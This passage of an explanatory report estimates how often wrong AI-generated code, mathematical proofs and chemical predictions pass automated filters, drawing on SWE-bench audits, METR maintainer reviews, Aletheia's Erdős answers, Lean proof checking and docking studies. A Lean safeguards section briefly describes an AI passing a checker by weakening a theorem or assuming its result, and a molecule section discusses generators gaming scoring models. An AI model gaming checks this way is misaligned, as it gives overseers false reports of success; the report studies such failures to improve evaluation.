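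The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told whether a human or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points below their score on the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it.

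Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of them, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers would therefore have rejected roughly 60% of the passing patches, or roughly 40% after the correction. METR describes the share as "roughly half".

The correction depends on only 47 human patches, and METR's published margin of error leaves out the resulting uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the corrected gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

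For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- The patch didn't fix the problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

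Only the first two reasons concern correctness in the sense used here. A long-winded patch can still do what people intended. Its author can usually tidy it up after a review, but the agents had no chance to do so. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human patches, even though their projects had already merged them and presumably used them for years. METR's gap therefore overstates the escape rate by an unknown amount. Quality still matters to a team that deploys code without reading it, because convoluted code makes the next error harder to find and fix.

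METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if maintainers thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and the models again scored about half as high as they had on the tests. Disagreement over finishing touches therefore can't explain the whole gap.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict and reject valid code. In METR's small check, this happened on only 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI found a bigger problem when it audited all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pass flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark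 was broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

Some of the broken tasks had tests that required a particular implementation or a detail missing from the instructions. Others had instructions that suggested the wrong behaviour. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak. On most of the other 180 or so broken tasks, a reasonable solution could fail.

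SWE-bench Verified has similar problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an audit which found that the bug report and the developers' change didn't match on 13.6% of the benchmark's tasks. These problems also affect Ahmed and colleagues' revision experiment, which relied on the benchmark's hidden tests.

Over-strict tests make a model's score too low and, when used as the stronger check, make the escape rate too high. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the tests they had added and found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details of the developers' own fix. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the accepted patches.

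*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) later audited SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding agents. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 15 patches that language models had labelled wrong even though they passed the tests. One researcher agreed with the label on 10 patches and the other on 12. The sample is tiny, but if SWE-ABS's rejections were mistaken equally often, the SWE-ABS escape rate would drop from 20% to between 13% and 16%.

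Pipelines that have agents write their own tests face both problems. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) evaluates such tests on 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate patches. In the best configuration, the agent's tests failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. They also accepted every correct candidate and rejected every wrong one on only 9% of tasks. This accept/reject standard is strict, since one mistake among many candidates fails the whole task. Even so, a test that reproduces a bug can clearly fail to tell good fixes from bad ones.

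### How far the older rates still apply

Most of these measurements predate the current models. The SWE-ABS patches come from submissions up to the end of 2025, and the newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models have since improved quickly. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The 20% from SWE-ABS is therefore probably too high for a current model on the same tasks. Suppose a new model solves 95% of SWE-bench Verified correctly, and 44% of its wrong patches pass the original tests, as was the case for the leading agent in 2025. Its escape rate would be about 2%. Even if 90% of its wrong patches passed, the rate would be under 5%.

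Teams tend to give better models harder work, though, and the older results are more relevant to that work. With the CodeContests tests, GPT-4o's escape rate was 0.5% on the easiest problems and 42% on the hardest. A new model working at the edge of its ability could have a high escape rate too. Weak tests also stay weak until somebody improves them, and Yu, Cao and colleagues rejected previously accepted patches on half of the 500 tasks. For a project like FFmpeg, where many changes have no test of their own, the escape rate will depend almost entirely on how often the model's code is correct.

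The table lists the main counts. Its rows use different judges and tasks, so the falling rates don't by themselves show that filters have improved.

| Study and population | Filter | Stronger judge | Wrong among accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues: GenProg patches | Project tests, run with faulty software | Corrected tests and manual analysis | 409 of 414 | 99% |
| The same patches | Project tests, run properly | Manual analysis and new tests | 105 of 110 | 95% |
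| Wu and colleagues: PraPR patches | Project tests | Researchers' labels | 1,905 of 1,988 | 96% |
| Li and colleagues: 1-billion-parameter model, APPS | Tests in the collection | Manual check | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| The same model, HumanEval | Tests in the collection | Manual check | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| The same model, CodeContests | Improved tests | Manual check | 2 of 50 (23 with slow programs) | 4% (46%) |
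| He and colleagues: GPT-4o, contest problems | CodeContests tests | Contest sites and official tests | Average of four difficulty levels | 15% |
| Chong and colleagues: GPT-4o, seven C projects | Project tests | Two reviewers | At least 64 of 124 | At least 52% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu: three agents, SWE-bench Verified | Official tests | All the developers' tests | 68 of 877 | 8% |
| The same patches | Official tests | Developers' tests, PatchDiff and manual review | About 97 of 877 (estimate) | 11%, or 31% if every undecided patch is wrong |
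| Yu, Cao and colleagues: 30 agents, SWE-bench Verified | Official tests | Strengthened tests | 2,184 of 11,041 | 20% |
| METR: five models, three projects | Official tests | Maintainers' decision to merge | Unmergeable, which includes correct code of poor quality | About 60%, or 40% after correction |

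## Wrong mathematics that passed automated checks

AI pipelines in mathematics use filters of very different strength. The simplest compares the final answer with a known one. A model acting as judge can also assess the reasoning, and a proof checker verifies every step. As filters get stronger, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from answering the wrong question rather than from faulty reasoning.

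### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Most maths benchmarks have an answer key, so a program can mark a solution by checking only its final answer. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people read solutions that passed this check. The solutions came from three general Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and the problems ranged from high-school contests to olympiads. Readers marked a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps or contained errors in logic, calculation or concepts. They could ignore slips that made no difference.

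One problem asks for the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*|, given that *f*(*x*) = *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed, without giving a reason, that *f*(0) = 1, *f*(½) = −1 and *f*(1) = 1. These values give *f*(*x*) = 8*x*² − 8*x* + 1 and a total of 17. The model checked that this function stays within the limits and gave 17 as the maximum.

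The answer is right, but the model had shown only that 17 is possible. A full solution must also show that nothing larger is possible. For any such function, *a* = 2*f*(0) + 2*f*(1) − 4*f*(½), so |*a*| is at most 8, and similar formulas show that |*b*| is at most 8 and |*c*| is at most 1.

On a contest problem, Llama 3.1 70B listed seven steps, including deriving and simplifying a formula, but carried out none of them and still ended with the correct number. In another solution, Qwen2.5-Math-7B calculated a sum as 3.32 instead of 3.85. Its final answer was still correct because the question needed only the whole-number part.

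The researchers sampled as many as 256 solutions per problem and had a scoring model help choose one. Accuracy rose both by the answer key and by human reading, but the gap between the two remained. The share of flawed solutions among those with the right answer, an escape rate, was higher on harder problems. On AIME, a difficult American school contest, it was also higher for the Llama models than for the Qwen ones. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. By comparison, Rao and colleagues' experts rejected 28% to 49% of passing solutions.

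Wang and colleagues also tried a looser standard, which counts a problem as solved if any sampled solution has the right answer. This added many successes, but a larger share of them were flawed. GPT-4o and two large open models couldn't replace the human readers, because they were poor at spotting the flawed solutions among 453 that people had already labelled.

All of these models are old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. The readers also counted missing justifications as flaws, some of which a good mathematician could have supplied. The flaws matter only when people want the reasoning itself, as a proof or as training data, rather than just the number. This filter can't be used on open problems, because they have no answer keys.

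### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent that used its Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. Part of the system judged solutions in ordinary language, and Aletheia's answers to 212 of the problems passed this check. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians then graded these answers and set aside 12 as ambiguous.

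| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The escape rate was 68.5% (137 of 200 answers) if an answer only had to solve the problem as worded, and 93.5% (187 of 200) if it had to answer what Erdős meant. Depending on how the 12 ambiguous answers are counted, the first rate could be anywhere from 65% to 70% and the second from 88% to 94%.

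The counts also give a minimum for the judge's false positive rate. No answer passed on the other 488 problems. If the judge was right to reject an answer on each of these, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some of the rejected answers were correct, the rate was higher.

The first round of human grading was quick, and most of the graders were not specialists in the problem's field, so some of their verdicts may be mistaken. They cut the pool to 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely. The team also contributed to the 50 misdirected answers by not giving Aletheia the database's definitions. Aletheia often interpreted a technical term in a different but legitimate sense, which tended to make the problem trivial. A better prompt might have prevented many of these answers.

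Of the 13 good answers, two were complete new solutions and three solved part of a problem. The other eight were for problems that already had published solutions. The team had at one stage counted nine new results, but the number fell to five as people searched the literature. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature and working out the intended question took longer than checking the proofs.

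The developers of later, stronger systems have not published counts like these, in which people graded nearly every answer that passed. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had put to AI systems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes how its model and ChatGPT went back and forth to verify the proofs, after which people sometimes picked the best of a few attempts. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recounts that OpenAI first thought one attempt was likely correct, then reassessed it after experts criticized it.

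Better generators should have lowered the escape rate considerably. If a judge accepts every correct answer and 22% of wrong ones, and the generator is right half the time, the escape rate is 18%. The judge might accept more than 22% of a stronger model's wrong answers, though, since Iyengar's results suggest that those errors are harder to catch.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker catches every error of reasoning unless the checker itself has a bug. In Lean, the formal language of the Riemann proof, a proof is an object whose type records which statement it proves. Here is a complete theorem:

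```lean
theorem apply_rule (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that, for any two propositions P and Q, if P implies Q and P holds, then Q holds. The proof is `h p`. Lean treats `h`, the proof that P implies Q, as a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying it to `p`, the proof of P, gives a proof of Q. Lean would reject `h h`, because `h` takes a proof of P and `h` itself isn't one.

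A proof with millions of lines consists of steps like this nested inside one another. People and AI models use large, complicated programs to find the steps, but a small kernel, like HOL Light's, checks every step of the finished proof. If a bug elsewhere produces a broken proof, the kernel rejects it.

The kernel can have bugs too. In August 2026 Lean's creator published a post-mortem on a soundness bug that could have let Lean accept a false theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions it as a reason some people distrust machine-checked proofs. Rechecking a proof with a second kernel reduces this risk, because separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Slides from Lean (2026) list the standard kernel and three others, one of them written in Lean.

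### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check *statement fidelity*, which is whether that statement has the same meaning as the original mathematical question.

Erdős problem 75, from the appendix to the Aletheia study, shows how a statement can go wrong. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give joined points different colours. A set of points is independent if no edge joins any two of them. The database listed a stronger version of the problem, which asks whether some graph has both of these properties:

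- Its chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity.
- Any *n* of its points include an independent set of at least *cn* points, for some fixed *c* above zero.

Aletheia answered yes. The points of its graph are pairs (*x*, *y*) with *x* < *y*, taken from a huge ordered set, and an edge joins (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). To find an independent set among any *n* of these pairs, assign each element that appears in them to group A or group B by coin toss. Keep the pairs whose first element is in A and whose second is in B. An edge can't join two kept pairs, because their shared element would have to be in both groups. Each pair has a one-in-four chance of being kept, so the average number kept is *n*/4, and some outcome must keep at least that many.

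A different part of the proof contained an invalid step, which the researchers repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about infinite sets. The repaired proof is valid, but it doesn't solve the intended problem, which also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Aletheia's graph has far more.

If someone had translated the listed version into Lean, Lean would have accepted the repaired proof, and the problem would have looked solved. Comparing the Lean code with the database entry wouldn't have exposed the mistake. For the main version of problem 75, even checking the original source wouldn't have helped, because the database had accurately copied the wording from a paper in which Erdős himself had misstated the problem. Outside experts noticed the mistake.

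Other mistakes come from the translation into Lean. Here is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, close to an example on the Xena blog:

```lean
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean as the claim that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* never equals *zⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is above 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. A pipeline that asks a model to prove or disprove each statement could get a valid disproof and might report that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. The opposite mistake is to include a condition that nothing satisfies. If the statement required *n* to be both above 2 and below 2, a short and worthless proof would pass.

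A formal statement can also be accurate but cover only part of what people want. According to the Lean slides, an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, up to a size limit. This rules out a serious failure, but a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, with a decompressor that did the same, would satisfy the same theorem. Tests still have to show that the output is smaller and that other programs can read it.

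### Safeguards and long statements

The main safeguard is to finalize the theorem statement before the AI starts work. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index, takes a challenge file with the statement and a solution file with the proof. It checks that the solution proves the named theorems using only permitted axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), so an AI can't pass by weakening the theorem or assuming the result.

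| What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The proof skips a step or assumes what it should prove | Look for placeholders and extra axioms |
| The AI changes the statement | Keep the statement in a separate file |
| The kernel has a bug | Recheck the proof with another kernel |
| The statement doesn't match the question | Have experts read the statement and its definitions |

Only the last row needs human judgment. On Lean's forum, Rute (2025) described a colleague's proposal to help outsiders see the problems in the other rows. Each open mathematical problem would have its own file, and anyone could paste a claimed solution into an online editor to see whether it failed to compile, altered the theorem or added axioms. Rute thought this would mainly help with cranks. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation accepts any solution that is correct and passes Comparator, even if the code is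 unreadable.

Reading the statement is quick if its terms are already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, because experts have checked the definitions there. Otherwise, someone has to read the new definitions too. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what is in Mathlib.

The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions to the general pattern. The author thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had managed to prove it.

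That is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But if a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't rule out that mistake.

Checking that code compiles can also be difficult. Anthropic asked the Xena author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines of Lean. The author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave the author temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

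These difficulties will multiply if AI formalises mathematics faster than people can check definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but opposes doing all of it as fast as possible, and predicts that a badly run effort would do lasting damage. Later proofs would depend on a library's definitions, so a mistaken definition could affect many theorems that Lean would correctly accept.

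### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had tried about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *OpenAI倒了一座“屎山”，数学家正捏着鼻子在里面淘金* (2026) that four days later nobody, including OpenAI's own researchers, had read the whole collection.

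OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). None of the three came with Lean code. OpenAI also repaired 14 other papers, according to Huxiu, and specialists who looked at papers in their own fields found some proofs wrong and others unreadable.

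Withdrawals count only the errors that somebody found, and that number depends on how much people have read. Dividing 3 by 722 to get 0.4%, or adding the 14 repairs to get 2.4%, therefore doesn't give a reliable escape rate. If mathematicians had carefully checked only 60 papers by the next day and found three wrong, the same three withdrawals would be consistent with an escape rate of 5%, more than ten times as high as 0.4%. The three withdrawals also weren't independent, since one mistake caused all of them.

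To estimate the rate, experts would have to check a random sample in full. It makes sense to sample from the roughly 400 papers without any Lean code, because their reasoning has had the least reliable check. Finding no errors in 60 papers would suggest a rate below 5%, as in the earlier example of software changes. The experts should count errors separately from repairable gaps, since a paper with such a gap may still have a true main theorem.

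About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but Lean had not verified all of those papers' main results. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

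Anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean checked the main result" would have been wrong 13% of the time. That figure is not an escape rate, because OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and the other results in those papers may well be correct. As of November 12, nobody had systematically compared the remaining statements with the papers or carried out the other recommended tests, though the blog's author saw no reason to expect any to fail.

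OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows the same difference between a formal proof and the claims around it. The conjecture said that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's six papers, dated December 4, 2026, also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean proof does not establish how many exist.

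### Reviews of ten earlier results

People have examined a smaller OpenAI release much more thoroughly. On August 1, 2026, the company announced ten results in fields from coding theory to quantum information. Its model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki went through 18 reviews of the ten and found no confirmed error in any main result that had survived further checking.

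Three of the ten had only one review, and the reviews varied in depth. The two authors had also organised the project and written some of the material they were assessing. The ten were probably some of OpenAI's best results, but even if they were a random sample of its output, finding no errors would be compatible with an escape rate of up to about 26%.

The main unresolved doubt is about a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the volume of certain geometric shapes. One of the two reviewers asked for major revision because several steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error, and the result has a Lean proof, so the doubt is about the written argument. Someone who only needs the inequality can use the Lean theorem after checking its statement, but anyone who wants to follow the written proof needs a fuller version.

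Later work supports some of the other results. A researcher outside OpenAI used AI assistance to find a separate counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. This confirms that the conjecture is false, but doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of counterexamples. Another researcher strengthened OpenAI's result on how hard it is to approximate the closest vector problem, a standard problem about grids of points. OpenAI had shown hardness up to a factor of *n*<sup>1/400</sup>, and the new result reaches almost *n*<sup>1/8</sup>. If both papers define the problem in the same way, the new theorem implies the old one. Such work also helps check that the problem was stated correctly, because the later researchers had to state it themselves.

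One review did report what looked like a serious mistake, a reversed condition in a proof about quantum parallel repetition. This field studies how well players can do when they play many copies of a game at once. The AI-written condition was

(1/(*n* − |*D*|)) Σ<sub>*i*∉*D*</sub> P(not *W<sub>i</sub>* | *W<sub>D</sub>*) > δ.

*W<sub>i</sub>* means winning game *i*, and *W<sub>D</sub>* means winning all the games in the set *D*. Under the condition, players who have won every game in *D* still lose the other games with an average probability above δ. In the manuscript, "not *W<sub>i</sub>*" appeared in the usual notation, as *W<sub>i</sub>* with a bar over it. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the extracted condition referred to winning the other games instead of losing them.

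The reviewers' objection made sense for the altered formula, but that formula wasn't in the manuscript. They withdrew the objection in August after seeing the typeset version. The proof needed no repair because the original condition was right. If the objection had stood, the measured escape rate for the ten results would have been 10% instead of zero.

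## Chemical and materials predictions that passed computational filters

An experiment can usually show whether a molecule binds to a protein, but computers can score candidates far faster than laboratories can make and test them. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched a library of 13.2 billion molecules for ones that block AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. They made and tested 241 of the about 50,000 molecules that passed their score cut-off, so the other 99.5% are still predictions.

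Three public databases each list around 100,000 crystalline compounds predicted to be stable, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). The team tried to make 34 of them. Other researchers search the same databases for superconductors and magnets, whether or not anyone has made the compounds.

### When an inactive molecule is an error

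Chemists usually report a *hit rate*, the share of tested candidates that turn out to be active. An inactive molecule is an error only if somebody claimed that it would be active, so subtracting the hit rate from 100% does not necessarily give an escape rate.

Suppose a team tests 100 high-scoring molecules and 25 of them work. The list was useful for choosing what to test. medchemash notes in *Virtual screening. Validated* that hit rates between 0.1% and 1% are not uncommon in screening, and at those rates the team would have had to test 2,500 to 25,000 molecules to find 25 hits. Testing the 75 inactive molecules cost money, but it misled nobody if the team treated all 100 only as candidates. If a supplier had sold all 100 as inhibitors, 75 of the labels would have been wrong.

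Published papers often blur the distinction between inactive molecules and wrong predictions that escaped a filter. For example, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports 205 active molecules and 336 "false positives" among those tested against the dopamine D4 receptor. The hit rate is 38%, but the other 62% is an escape rate only if a good score was meant as a prediction that the molecule binds.

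A hit rate also depends on how potent a molecule must be to count as a hit. A lower inhibition constant means a more potent molecule. Of Mailhot and colleagues' 241 molecules, 106 (44%) blocked AmpC with an inhibition constant below 400 micromolar, 50 (21%) below 40 micromolar, and 24 (10%) below 10 micromolar.

If a database lists an unstable crystal as stable, the entry is wrong even if nobody ever wanted to use the crystal. Announcing a known material as new is also a mistake, and a literature search can expose it without an experiment.

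### Docking and the top of the list

Most large searches for molecules use *docking* as the filter. The software tries each molecule in many positions in the pocket of a three-dimensional protein model and scores how well it fits. To score billions of molecules, it has to approximate the physics, for instance by estimating the energy needed to strip the water from a molecule before it binds.

Since 2016, virtual screening libraries have grown from 3.5 million molecules to over 29 billion, nearly all of which suppliers make only to order. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) examined how this growth affects the top-ranked molecules. They docked at least hundreds of millions of molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of different sizes to simulate smaller libraries. The scores of the 5,000 best molecules improved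 by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in library size.

The very best scores improved faster than that, but when the researchers inspected these molecules, they found that the scores came from gaps in the scoring method. Some molecules were bent into shapes that would take a lot of energy to hold, and for others the software had underestimated the energy needed to remove water. Some were in the wrong *tautomer*, a version of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 had this last fault. Such artefacts had almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000 molecules.

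A simple example from the paper shows how a larger library can fill the top scores with artefacts, even when the scoring method is equally accurate. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that scores better than any real binder, and a laboratory can test only the 100 top-scoring molecules. A library of a million contains 10 artefacts, so 10 of the molecules tested would be artefacts. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so all 100 would be. Yano and colleagues predict the same effect in their analysis of choosing the top-scoring answer.

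Chemists normally try out a docking set-up on known molecules before a big search, but a small trial is unlikely to contain an artefact that occurs once in 100,000 molecules. The faults also differed between receptors, so fixing one didn't prevent the next. Lyu and colleagues suggest also testing molecules from further down the list, because the top million in a billion-molecule screen may have nearly the same chance of binding. They simulated taking 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million. For the larger libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among the 100 chosen molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

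### Larger libraries still gave higher hit rates

Despite these artefacts, laboratory hit rates rose as libraries grew. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, Liu and colleagues (2025) docked 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC and tested 1,521 of them. They compared the results with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, from which chemists had tested only 44. Mailhot and colleagues then docked 13.2 billion. In the table, a hit is a molecule with an inhibition constant below about 400 micromolar.

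| Library | Molecules counted | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 | 22% |
| 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 | 44% |

The second row comes from medchemash's account, which excludes molecules that caused problems in the assay or ranked outside the top 1% by score. Mailhot and colleagues give 2%, 25% and 37% for the same three screens. They evidently used a stricter cut-off and a different selection of molecules from the middle screen.

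The first row is weak evidence. With 5 hits out of 44, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%, which includes the second screen's 22%. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 molecules, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests.

Comparisons of equal numbers of molecules are more convincing. According to medchemash, 44 molecules picked from the 1.7-billion screen would have had a hit rate of 48%, against 11% for the 44 from the smaller one. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 high-scoring molecules from each of the two larger screens. The larger library gave 27 inhibitors below 13 micromolar and the smaller one gave 11. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* adds some support from a second protein. A library of 2.6 billion yielded more potent molecules than one of 7 million, although the researchers tested only 34 from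 the small library.

Lyu and colleagues were right about the artefacts, but larger libraries are still better. The artefacts are concentrated at the extreme top of the ranking, and a larger library also adds many real binders just below them. Mailhot and colleagues put the best hit rates at around the top 1 in 100,000, with artefacts beginning to appear within the top 1 in a million. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, the top 1 in a million is 13,200 molecules, so anyone who took only the 100 best scores would be choosing entirely from the range where artefacts appear.

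The researchers considered only charged molecules of the kind AmpC is known to bind, applied further filters, and had people pick from what was left, rather than simply taking the best scores. The published hit rates are for that whole process, so a pipeline that published its top-ranked molecules without human review could do much worse.

### Checking docking with another method

Rescoring the top-ranked molecules with a different method can replace some of this human judgment. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes a test that used slower physical calculations to rescore high-ranking candidates for blocking the enzyme AmpC. The researchers had 128 molecules made, including 39 that the calculations had flagged as likely artefacts. None of the 39 detectably blocked the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did.

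Without the second method, the hit rate for the same 128 molecules would have been 40%. Other laboratories shouldn't expect the same gain, because it depends on how many flagged molecules the researchers chose to include. It is more informative that none of the flagged molecules was active. By the rule of three, at most about 8% of such molecules are likely to be active, so the second filter discards few active ones.

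An older method can be a better filter than a newer one. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compares docking with Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, two AI models that predict how a protein and a molecule fit together. Its AmpC set contains 247 inhibitors among 1,293 tested molecules. Docking ranked a randomly chosen inhibitor above a randomly chosen inactive molecule about 77% of the time, compared with 68% for Boltz-2 and about 61% for AlphaFold 3. Docking had already selected all of these molecules, which would normally make it harder for docking to separate them further. On the D4 receptor, docking and Boltz-2 did equally well, at about 71%.

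### Molecules optimised against a scoring model

A docking library contains molecules that a supplier has already listed. A molecule generator can create new ones and keep changing them to improve their score, which can lead it to molecules that the scoring method overrates. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a generator scored by docking may add long, floppy carbon chains, which raise the score by touching more of the protein but make the molecule a worse drug.

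Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues tested for this in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019). They used public data on three proteins that matter in medicine and split the known molecules for each protein into two halves. They then trained three models of the same type to predict whether a molecule is active:

- The search model learned from the first half, and the generator tried to maximise its score.
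- A second model learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- A third model learned from the other half.

All three models were about equally accurate, and chemists would normally treat them as interchangeable. A generated molecule with features that really make molecules active should have scored highly on all three. As the search went on, scores from the model used in the search kept climbing, but scores from the other two levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the high scores had partly overfitted to the search model.

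A trivial generator that made tiny changes to molecules from the training data beat all but one of the serious generators on GuacaMol, a standard benchmark, because the benchmark counted almost any change as novel.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the diverging scores but disagreed about the cause. They set aside a tenth of each dataset before training any models, then scored those molecules, none of which came from a generator. The models' scores already diverged. For EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers, the molecules that the search model rated highest scored 0.5 to 0.6 on that model but below 0.2 on the model trained on the other half of the data. A generator that only found more such molecules would have produced the same gap.

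The original datasets were small, with at most 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active. When Langevin and colleagues built two new tasks on which the models agreed from the start, the gap did not appear. They added that this result doesn't rule out exploitation in the original experiment, where many of the generated molecules were also unstable or impossible to make.

Their explanation suggests that fixing such a pipeline requires better data and better predictive models rather than a different generator. It helps less if someone has only the finished molecule and its score, because a score of 0.9 from the search model is too optimistic either way. Neither team made any of the molecules, so the experiments show that the models disagree, but not how many molecules would have failed.

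Renz and colleagues proposed stopping the search when the third model's score stops rising. This gives up half of the training data, which small projects can hardly spare. It also uses the third model to choose the output, so that model is no longer a fully held-out test. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* later traced reward hacking to molecules unlike the predictor's training data.

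### Designed proteins

Protein designers can test many candidates at once. For *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, researchers put about 80,000 designs for four targets on the surfaces of yeast cells and sorted the cells by whether they stuck to the target. Even so, filters had first cut the designs for each target from about two million to 20,000.

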